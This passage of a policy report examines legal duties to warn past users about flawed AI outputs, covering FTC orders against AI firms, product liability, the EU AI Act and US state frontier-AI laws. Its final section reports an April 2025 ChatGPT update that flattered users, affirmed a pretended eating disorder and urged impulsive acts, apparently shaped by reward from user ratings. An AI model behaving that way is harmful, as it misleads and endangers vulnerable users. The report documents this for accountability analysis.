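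Article 19 could go further. A company that corrects personal data must tell each recipient of the old version, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If a chatbot told a landlord that a prospective tenant had a criminal record, and the tenant got this corrected, the provider would apparently have to tell the landlord. Lawyers could argue about whether a chatbot user is a "recipient", and whether blocking a name counts as correcting it. A wrong dose would not be covered either way, because it isn't information about a person.

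This gap exists partly for practical reasons. A stolen customer file already lists the people affected, but there is no ready-made list of people who received a wrong answer. A provider with user accounts and stored conversations could often compile one, much as OpenAI combined its logs in 2023. But it would have to search what people had asked, not just when they were online, and that would intrude on their privacy. The GDPR also doesn't require a company to keep personal data just so it can identify people later.

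## US orders to tell customers that AI claims were overstated

Since late 2024, at least three AI companies have had to write to past customers about claims they could not support. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could require this without a special AI law because it enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Each company agreed to its order in a settlement, without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations. These orders, which carry deadlines and penalties, are the closest existing equivalent to a duty to tell past users that a product's capabilities were overstated. Their weakness is that the notices deal with advertising or contracts and never suggest that customers check what the product has already given them.

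### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's complaint, the company advertised that the chatbot could draft demand letters, contracts and small claims filings, and fight parking tickets. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether the chatbot did this as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The company also claimed that it could find legal violations on a small business's website using only the owner's email address.

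The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 14 January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, which the FTC could use to compensate customers. The company also had to stop advertising that its product works like a human lawyer unless it had evidence.

DoNotPay had to identify everyone who newly subscribed between the start of 2021 and the end of 2023, as far as its records allowed, and email those whose addresses it had. It had 180 days to do this, until 13 July 2025. If it identified more customers within a year of the order, it had to email them within 30 days. At the end of that year it had to report on the programme to the FTC, under penalty of perjury, and state how many customers it had identified. The order covers only people who first subscribed in those years, so someone who joined in 2020 and was still using the service in 2022 would get no email.

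The FTC has sometimes overstated what this notice tells customers. On its case page, the FTC calls it a warning about the limitations of the service's law-related features, and it used similar words in letters to people who had commented on the settlement (FTC, 2025). But the email doesn't mention any limitations. It tells customers that the FTC considers some of DoNotPay's advertising false and unsupported, such as the comparison with a human lawyer. It also says that the company has stopped making such claims and links to more information. In its formal analysis, the FTC more accurately called the email a notice of the order and the settlement.

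Suppose a café owner used DoNotPay in 2022 to write a supplier contract that is still in force. The email tells the owner that an advertisement lacked proof, but it doesn't suggest showing the contract to a lawyer. A busy person could easily read it as a dispute between a company and a regulator. Another owner, who had used the website check and been told that everything was fine, would learn even less, because the email doesn't mention that feature.

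This wording can reasonably be defended, because the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had not tested its legal features, not that any given contract was defective, and the email could hardly announce errors that nobody had found. But it could have told customers that nobody had tested the legal features and that they should get advice on any document they still relied on. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to require clear disclaimers about possible inaccuracies in the legal advice. The FTC declined, mainly because the order already barred DoNotPay from overstating its abilities again, a ban that protects future customers but doesn't help the café owner.

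ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports a spokesperson's defence that the case concerned "a few hundred customers" of services the company had long since discontinued. DoNotPay had an obvious interest in giving a low number. But if the number is right, most people who got the email had never used those services, and advice to see a lawyer would have worried many of them needlessly. A better order might have required a short email to everyone and a more specific one to customers whose accounts showed they had generated a legal document.

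### An AI detector with 98% claimed accuracy

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and claimed it was 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The agency's consumer protection director said the tool "did no better than a coin toss". CyberScoop, citing the complaint, reports that Workado took the underlying model from Hugging Face and did not build or train it. The model's developers had trained it only on academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy.

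The meaning of the 53% figure isn't entirely clear. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes it as the tool's accuracy on AI-written non-academic text. If so, the tool missed nearly half of that text, but the figure doesn't measure how often it mistook human writing for AI writing.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 for Workado sets out much the same procedure as the DoNotPay order, with the same 180-day and 30-day deadlines. It covers everyone who subscribed to Workado's detection tools, whenever they joined. Workado must report both how many customers it identified and how many it notified, while the DoNotPay order specifies only the number identified.

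In the prescribed email, Workado tells customers that it claimed 98% accuracy and that the FTC says it had no proof. The email omits the 53% test result and the fact that the model was trained on academic text, which would have helped marketers understand why it might fail on their work. A reader could reasonably conclude that the true figure was perhaps 90% and that the company had kept poor records. Workado then says it hopes customers will "use the tool as a guide to further improve your writing", which encourages those who don't know about the test result to keep using it.

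The FTC may have omitted the figure because Workado had not admitted it. But the email presents one allegation as the FTC's view, and it could have presented the test result the same way.

Another advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to have Workado tell customers that they could cancel their subscriptions. The FTC refused, saying the existing terms were adequate for the conduct it had alleged. The group seems to have wanted little more than a reminder, since it referred to customers' "ability to cancel" and not to a new right. The group also asked that Workado publish the accuracy of any detection tool on its website, and the FTC refused that too.

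The FTC's analysis of the proposed order described a duty to post a statement on Workado's website about the evidence behind any new accuracy claim. The final order does not include that duty, although its definitions still refer to such a provision by title. A public statement would have been useful to people who had never bought the tool but whose writing a customer had run through it.

Suppose a client refused to pay a freelance writer because the detector had labelled the writer's article as AI-written. The client gets an email about advertising claims, but it doesn't ask the client to reconsider, and nobody has to notify the writer. How often this happened is unknown. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* describes the tool as a way for marketers to find and rewrite AI-sounding sentences in their own copy, so false accusations may have been rarer than with a detector for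 teachers. But Workado also marketed it to people who wanted to know whether someone else's online content was AI-generated, and a similar order against a company that sold a detector to schools would not require notice to any of the students falsely accused because of it.

### Evolv and the right to cancel

Evolv sells walk-through security scanners that use AI to pick out weapons. According to the FTC, it advertised that they would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The scanners were in more than 800 American schools. In October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. When the school made its scanners more sensitive, the false alarm rate reached 50%.

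A court order of 5 December 2024, which the FTC negotiated with Evolv, required the company to notify some schools and let them cancel their multi-year contracts. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the terms. Evolv had seven days to email the eligible schools, using prescribed wording and a subject line that mentioned the option to cancel, and could not add any other message. It also had to try to find out whether each school had opened the email. If there was no sign of this after 20 working days, it had to send the notice by tracked post within another ten. A school then had 60 days to cancel with a short online form, and could keep the scanners until a convenient date such as the end of term.

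This is the best delivery procedure of the three. The deadline is weeks shorter than the one for vehicle recall letters, and it includes a check on whether anyone opened the email, while car makers still have a problem with unopened first-class letters. But Evolv had far fewer customers to reach than a consumer chatbot has.

The order covers a much narrower group of customers. It applies to schools and school districts that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023. It leaves out those that had first run a trial of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added more scanners more than 45 days after first using them. This is probably because these buyers had a chance to see how the product performed before committing themselves. That makes sense for deciding who deserves a way out of a contract, but not for deciding who gets a safety warning, because a knife that gets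 past a scanner is just as dangerous in a district with twenty scanners.

The notice is also a poor safety warning. Evolv tells schools that the FTC considered some of its marketing misleading, but does not mention knives, missed weapons or false alarms. A head teacher who kept the scanners would not learn from the notice that bag searches might still be necessary.

Evolv (2025) announced after the deadline that five of the 65 customers who could cancel had done so. Those five had 24 of the group's 237 scanners, and all of them asked to keep using the scanners until the end of the school year. Four other customers had bought more since the settlement. The company presented this as 92% of customers choosing to stay, which is only loosely true, because contracts continued unless schools cancelled them, and a school where nobody read the email would also count as staying. The order required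 Evolv to record which customers opened the notice, but the company's announcement doesn't give that number. Many schools may also have stayed because they had no replacement ready or didn't want to explain to parents why the scanners were gone.

The FTC's commissioners disagreed about whether it could order this remedy. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the legal provision the FTC relied on against Evolv allows injunctions but not refunds for past deception. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) argued that the schools' contracts contained no right to cancel, so the notice created one, and that excusing future payments amounted to a refund. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) replied that the order only stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts it had won through misleading claims, and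 did not refund money already paid. Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, still put the order on "the very edge" of the agency's authority.

Neither objected to telling customers about the settlement, so an FTC order that makes a company inform customers seems less open to legal challenge than one that rewrites their contracts. More informative notices would not have raised the same problem.

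### Orders of 2026

The FTC has not made notices a standard remedy. Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms told small businesses that an AI service called "Active Listening" could target advertisements based on conversations that people's phones and smart speakers overheard. The FTC alleged in May 2026 that the service did not listen to any conversations and that customers instead received email lists the firms had bought from data brokers. FTC (2026) announced final orders in August that require the three firms to pay a total of $930,000, including $880,000 from Cox Media Group.

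The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires Cox Media Group to give the FTC enough customer information to compensate buyers, but doesn't require the company to write to anyone. Customers who receive a payment will presumably find out why, and may trust a regulator more than the company that misled them. The FTC may also use leftover money to inform consumers, but it doesn't have to.

Some companies cannot afford to compensate their customers. MLex's *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Air AI, which had sold business software to entrepreneurs, agreed to an $18 million judgment, most of which the FTC suspended because the company and its operators could not pay. A nearly bankrupt company can usually still email its customers, which is one argument for ordering notices even when it cannot pay refunds.

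In January 2026, the FTC reached another settlement, this one over Growth Cave's claim that its AI software would automate almost all the work of running an online course. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) describes a ban on misrepresenting what AI will do for a product's profitability or efficiency, which again applies to future sales.

The remedies for customers differ a good deal:

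| Company | Overstated claim | Who gets a notice | Time allowed | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv | Scanners detect all weapons | Some schools that signed from April 2022 to June 2023 | 7 days | Right to cancel |
| DoNotPay | Chatbot works like a human lawyer | New subscribers from 2021 to 2023 | 180 days | $193,000 payment to the FTC |
| Workado | Detector is 98% accurate | All subscribers to its detection tools | 180 days | None |
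| Cox Media Group and partners | AI targets advertisements using overheard conversations | Nobody | None | $930,000 for compensation |

### How far the model could stretch

These orders have some features worth copying. The FTC approves the text, so a company can't hide the news in a promotional product update. Breaking a final order can cost up to $53,088 per violation, and a false report to the FTC can lead to a perjury charge. The voluntary programme for British GPs with wrong QRISK2 scores had much weaker sanctions.

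But customers hear nothing until the FTC has investigated the company and concluded a case. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counted 13 FTC cases over exaggerated AI claims between 2024 and May 2026, few for an industry of this size. The process also works best when the company cooperates. DLA Piper explains that without a settlement, the FTC would have needed to win an administrative case and then bring a second one in federal court to get compensation from Cox Media Group. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* reports that in March 2026 a federal appeals court vacated an FTC order against Intuit made through the agency's in-house procedure. That ruling doesn't obviously affect settlements, but it may make companies less willing to settle. The FTC can also cancel its own orders, as it did in December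 2025 with one against the AI company Rytr.

The notices are very late. Someone who subscribed to DoNotPay in January 2021 could have waited four and a half years for the email, when any small claims case would probably have been over. The deadline for sending it was almost ten months after the FTC made its complaint public in September 2024. Evolv had to email its customers within about two weeks of the FTC's announcement, so an earlier deadline could have avoided much of that delay. The years before the announcement are harder to shorten, because the FTC has to hear about a claim, investigate it and negotiate.

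A notice in this form also reaches only customers whose contact details the company has kept. The DoNotPay and Workado orders do not require the companies to inform anyone else through a public announcement, although the FTC publicized the orders itself. The same order against a chatbot company would miss people who used the free version without an account and anyone who had only relied on a subscriber's output.

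There is also very little evidence about the results. Evolv published its cancellations, but DoNotPay does not appear to have published how many people it emailed, and neither its order nor Workado's requires publication. DoNotPay's report to the FTC was due in January 2026. The FTC could routinely release such numbers, as NHTSA does with completion rates for vehicle recalls. But they would show only how many emails were sent, not how many subscribers then showed an old contract to a lawyer.

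More customers might do so if the FTC changed what it asks companies to write. A deception case concerns what a company told buyers, so the notice corrects the sales claims and doesn't mention past outputs. If clinics had bought a chatbot on the false promise that it checked every dose, an email modelled on DoNotPay's would inform them that the advertising lacked proof, but it wouldn't include instructions for staff to resume their own checks or recheck doses they had already recorded. The FTC could require two more sentences with those instructions in its next settlement. If the FTC never brought a case, the clinics would have to rely on whatever duty to warn ordinary liability law imposes.

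## What product liability law and AI statutes require

American liability law includes a duty to warn customers about dangers discovered after a sale, but it normally applies only once someone has been hurt, and it may not cover chatbots. Newer AI statutes set firmer deadlines, but the reports they require go mostly to officials or other businesses.

### The post-sale duty to warn

The usual statement of the duty is section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A Restatement is a summary of judge-made law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, and it binds nobody until a state's courts adopt it. The Institute approved this one in May 1997, according to Henderson, Patterson and colleagues (1997), in *Restatement Third, Torts*. Under section 10, a seller is liable for harm that results from its failure to warn after a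 sale, if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. That depends on four conditions:

1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
2. It can identify the people it might warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. It can communicate the warning effectively, and those people can act on it.
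4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving a warning.

According to Law Journal Newsletters (2003), the injured person has to prove all four. The article also quotes a description of post-sale warnings as a "monster duty", because a company could owe them for products it sold decades ago.

The company whose chatbot gave the wrong maximum dose for six weeks knew about the risk once the pharmacist had written to it. Whether it should have known earlier is harder to settle. According to the Restatement's official comments, constantly monitoring products in use is too much to ask of most manufacturers, with prescription drugs as the main exception. That reasoning is weaker for a chatbot, because every answer comes from its provider's servers, and the provider can test the model at any time. The first condition also excludes most purely financial losses, so bad tax advice wouldn't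 normally qualify.

The second condition causes the most trouble. According to the comments, a seller doesn't necessarily need names and addresses, because its records may show which group of people used the product. If it has no such records, the duty may not arise. A chatbot provider could be in either position, depending on how each person used the service:

- If the father had an account and his conversations are still stored, the provider can search for questions about the medicine and email him.
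- If he had an account but deleted the conversation, the provider may know only that he was active during those six weeks. It could still write to everyone who was, which might mean millions of emails to reach a few hundred people.
- If he used the chatbot without an account, the provider probably can't identify him.
- If he asked through a pharmacy's app, the provider can identify the pharmacy, and the pharmacy may be able to identify him.

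The care home residents are even harder to identify, because only the manager who pasted the dose into the staff's sheet knows who they are.

A company can therefore weaken its duty by keeping fewer records. Laboratories can't do this because they are required to keep records. A court might decide that a reasonable chatbot company would have kept at least an email address, but the wording of section 10 concerns the people a seller can identify, even if better records would have let it identify more. Companies also have good privacy reasons to store less.

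An email can satisfy the third condition if it includes the correct dose, but a vague message about unreliable medical answers might not. The fourth condition seems easy to meet here, since an email costs almost nothing and an overdose can be fatal. A company could reply that millions of unnecessary warnings are also a burden, and experience with drug warnings provides some support for that argument.

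On these facts, the father has a decent argument that the company owed him a warning. But section 10 doesn't set a deadline for the warning or specify its form. He could sue only after he or someone in his family was injured, and he would have to persuade a court that a warning would have prevented the injury. To dispute this, the company's lawyers could point out that a large share of car owners ignore recall letters.

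State courts also disagree about the duty to warn after a sale. In a Pennsylvania case, Hope DeSantis argued that the maker of a 1964 refrigeration system should have told the system's owner about a part it began recommending years later. The court set out section 10 at length but declined to adopt it. The federal district court in New Hampshire ordered written arguments on whether that state would recognise the duty.

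The Pennsylvania dispute was largely about an improvement to a product that may have been sound when sold. Courts are understandably reluctant to make companies write to old customers about every improvement, and chatbot developers release new models every few months. The father's case is stronger because the answer he received was already wrong when he got it.

### Why there is no general duty to recall

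Section 11 of the Restatement, which covers recalls, is much narrower. A seller can be liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation requires the recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly.

Bexis (2024), writing for a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, quotes the official comments' two main reasons against a recall duty. One is that manufacturers would face "incalculable costs" if they had to recall older models after every safety improvement. The other is that agencies can gather data on a recall's consequences, while a jury hears about one accident. Bexis adds that courts in many states have refused to create a recall duty, whether or not they follow the newer Restatement.

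The cost argument is less convincing for a hosted chatbot, which the provider can switch off or replace without collecting anything from customers. The argument about agencies applies only if an agency oversees the product. NHTSA regulates carmakers, but general-purpose chatbots have no comparable regulator in the United States.

The lack of a recall duty matters less to past users than it might seem, because withdrawing a chatbot doesn't correct its old answers. The rule about careless voluntary recalls could matter more. If courts applied the same reasoning to warnings, a provider that warned half the people on its list and then stopped might be worse off than one that warned nobody. That would be unfortunate, but a court could reduce the risk by accepting any honest and competent attempt to warn.

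### Whether a chatbot is a product

Sections 10 and 11 apply only to products, a word American courts long reserved mostly for physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable for them. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. It also suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product.

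The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes the company's argument that its app was software and not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) calls the ruling the first of its kind.

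The judge accepted that the app was a product, but only for claims about defects in its design, not about the ideas or expressions within it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*. The ruling is also preliminary, because the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) took the mother's allegations as true, as courts do when deciding whether to dismiss a case early. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the product question as still open.

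A wrong dose is hard to classify as either design or content. The company would call it a false statement, like a mistake in a book about mushrooms. The father could answer that his complaint is that the system doesn't check doses against an official reference, which is a matter of design. His argument has some force, because nobody at the company wrote that sentence or decided to publish it. But if courts accepted this argument for every mistake, the exception for ideas and expressions would mean very little.

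A group of cases in California may provide a better test. On 3 February 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judge Murphy (2026) ordered the coordination of lawsuits against OpenAI, of which there are twelve according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. The first two allegations are mainly about how the chatbot behaves, while the third is close to an allegation about content, so a court may have to distinguish the two.

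Other rulings have been about procedure. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a case over a killing and suicide that a family blames on ChatGPT, but the dispute described in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* was about a parallel lawsuit in state court. According to Mondaq, courts have not yet adopted a general theory of duty or defect for generative AI. These cases are also about warnings that users should have had while talking to the chatbot, so even a win for the families might not settle whether there is a duty to warn users afterwards.

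Congress could settle whether AI systems count as products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would make AI systems "covered products" and let individuals and attorneys general sue in federal court within four years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The bill would also allow lawsuits over harm that occurred before it became law, which the firm thinks could be challenged as unfair.

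According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, the bill would make developers liable for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. Liability for broken warranties would suit cases where a developer overstates what a system can do, such as by falsely promising that a chatbot checks every dose. Liability for inadequate warnings would help past users only if it covered flaws that developers discover after release. PolicySoup lists the bill as in committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

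### The EU's new liability directive

European law is clearer about software. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), defines software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, and the previous directive still governs older ones. Courts may have to decide whether a new model inside an existing chatbot counts as a new product or an update to an old one.

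Under the directive, an injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. Anyone who suffers damage can claim, so the care home residents would have the same rights as the father. The damage must be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or loss of private property or data. A café owner who lost money because of a badly drafted contract would have no claim.

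The directive also makes companies responsible for longer. A kettle maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the kettle went on sale. A software maker can't use this defence if the defect comes from something within its control, whether that is the software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. Control includes the ability to supply updates, which a company always has when it runs a chatbot on its own servers. Under Article 7, a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists, which protects developers who release improved models.

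A chatbot's answers may still fall outside the directive. Under its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, information is not a product, with e-books and media files given as examples. The EU's highest court reached a similar conclusion under the old directive in *VI v. Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. For the person who follows it, a wrong dose from a chatbot is much like the newspaper's error. But answering questions is what the software is for, so an answer that could poison someone is arguably a failure of the software itself.

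The directive doesn't require a company to tell past users about a flaw, but it indirectly encourages a warning. A company that may have to pay for every injury has a financial reason to prevent further injuries, and emailing users is a cheap way to do it. A court can also reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, which might include ignoring a clear warning.

A warning tells people that they may have a claim. Courts also consider recalls and other safety interventions when deciding whether a product was defective. A legal department worried about liability could therefore decide to fix the model and say nothing, and some injured people would then never connect their injury with the chatbot. But silence can leave the company open to claims for longer. People have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A notice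 can start that period. Without one, the company may face claims for up to ten years, or 25 if the injury took a long time to appear.

### Who must be told under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to tell others about flaws. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include certain systems used in recruitment, education, law enforcement and essential services, and safety components in regulated products. A general chatbot is usually not high-risk.

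*Article 20* of the EU AI Act requires a provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and its authorised representative. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

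The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. So if the wrong dose had come from a high-risk system, the provider would have had to inform the care home, but not the father. The European Commission's *Article 3* also defines a recall narrowly, as getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that deployers have received. Unlike a vehicle recall, it doesn't include a letter to users, and a provider could complete one without anyone checking the system's past outputs.

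Suppose a recruitment tool has been marking down everyone who took a career break. The provider discovers this and tells the employers who use the tool, as Article 20 of the Act requires. The employers get a corrected version. But the provider doesn't have to contact the applicants who lost interviews because of the flaw, and Article 20 doesn't require the employers to contact them either. Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision that relied on a high-risk system, but they have to ask for it, and a rejected applicant who doesn't know about the flaw has little reason to ask.

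The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened, within 15 days of becoming aware of them. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, major damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights law. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers may submit an incomplete report first. They must inform the authorities before any investigation that would alter the system and might obscure what went wrong.

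The career-break flaw could well be a serious incident of this kind if it amounted to sex discrimination. The authority would then have to inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. The applicants are still not among those who must be told. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system for authorities, and the Act lets the authorities decide what to do next.

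General-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots, have separate rules. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission and national authorities without undue delay (Recital 115). If the wrong dose put a care home resident in hospital, the provider of such a model would probably have to tell the Commission's AI Office but not the father.

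Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation up to date for companies that build on those models. A careful pharmacy that builds on one might learn of a newly discovered flaw from the documentation, but making a document available is much weaker than sending a warning.

### Which EU rules apply now

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, as the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. The high-risk rules were due to follow a year later, but the EU postponed most of them, including Article 20, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated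 products. It did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

It is less clear when Article 73 takes effect. It is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and the unofficial guide artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says the reporting duty begins in December 2027 or August 2028. The bank's reading seems more practical, because the article covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been delayed, but a provider that relies on it still takes a small risk.

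The high-risk rules will also generally exempt systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A flawed recruitment tool from 2026 could therefore remain exempt from Article 20 for years, although systems used by public bodies must comply by August 2030.

### Safety warnings to consumers

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, is the EU law that comes closest to imposing a duty to warn past users. Its rule on direct notice to identifiable consumers covers "safety warnings" as well as recalls, so a company may have to contact people even when it isn't recalling a product. It must also use customer data it already holds for other purposes, such as loyalty schemes, to reach them.

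It isn't clear that this applies to a standalone chatbot. The regulation defines a product as "any item" that consumers are likely to use, including one supplied free or as part of a service. That definition doesn't mention software, whereas the Product Liability Directive lists it expressly. The regulation does tell companies to consider a product's ability to learn and evolve, which shows that lawmakers had software in mind, but possibly only software inside a toy or a thermostat. An app installed on a phone looks more like an item than a website does, but it would be odd for the right to a warning to depend on that.

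The regulation also covers only health and safety. A provider that accepted that the regulation applied would have to warn the father about the dose, but would not have to warn a customer after a chatbot misstated a refund policy.

### State laws on the largest AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most powerful "frontier" models. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

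The law defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers catastrophic harm; theft of, tampering with, or loss of control over a model, if it leads to injury; and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe is a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Ordinary wrong advice about medicines is not one of those kinds, however many people it harms.

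Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the state's emergency office must publish an annual summary, but it will be anonymised, so users won't be able to learn from it whether an incident involved their chatbot. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed public report on a security hole could help attackers. That concern doesn't apply when a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a drug, and publicity in that case is mostly helpful.

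New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report to the state within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main new requirement is an annual independent audit from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor might find a flaw that the company had missed or played down, but the audit itself doesn't notify users.

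### Recipients, triggers and deadlines

Only two of the rules in this table could require a company to warn ordinary users, and it is uncertain whether either covers a chatbot.

| Rule | Trigger | Who must hear | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement, section 10 | Substantial risk that the seller knows or should know about | People it can identify and reach | None, only what is reasonable | In states that accept it, for products |
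| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Recall, or information needed for safe use | Affected consumers, then the public | Without undue delay | Yes, but perhaps not for standalone software |
| EU Product Liability Directive | None | Nobody | None | For products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | High-risk system that breaks the Act | Distributors, deployers and importers, plus authorities if there is a risk | Immediate correction, with no separate time limit for notice | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
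| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Authorities | 15 days, or 10 or 2 in some cases | Disputed, probably from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Serious incident | AI Office and national authorities | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | Since January 2026 |
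| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | State officials | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit | Independent auditor | Each year from 2028 | From January 2027 |

European officials may be able to order a warning even where no rule automatically requires one. The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for enforcing the Act against chatbots whose developer also built the underlying model, which includes most popular chatbots. It also gave the office the corrective powers of a national product safety authority. Under the EU regulation that lists them, those powers include requiring a company to alert end users at risk. A company that disobeys can be fined. The office can also order companies to keep data it needs for an investigation, which could stop a provider from deleting the conversations that would show whom to warn.

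Such an order would probably have to rest on a breach of the Act, which contains few requirements about the accuracy of a general chatbot's answers. A provider could therefore challenge an order to write to everyone who had received an answer with the wrong dose. The AI Office would also have to find out about the error, and the provider might have no duty to report it unless someone had been seriously harmed.

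## What chatbot developers did when they found flaws

Almost no law clearly requires chatbot providers to warn people about bad answers, so providers have mostly decided for themselves what to tell past users. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published frank accounts of flaws in their models, with causes and dates. These accounts mostly explain how the company will avoid repeating the mistake, and offer very little to someone who still has an answer from the faulty period. Anthropic notified affected parties individually in one case, but they were organisations whose websites its model had misused.

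### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

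This was a flaw by OpenAI's own standard, because its guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discourage sycophancy. The company thinks several changes combined to cause it, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, so the ratings probably pushed the model towards agreement and weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

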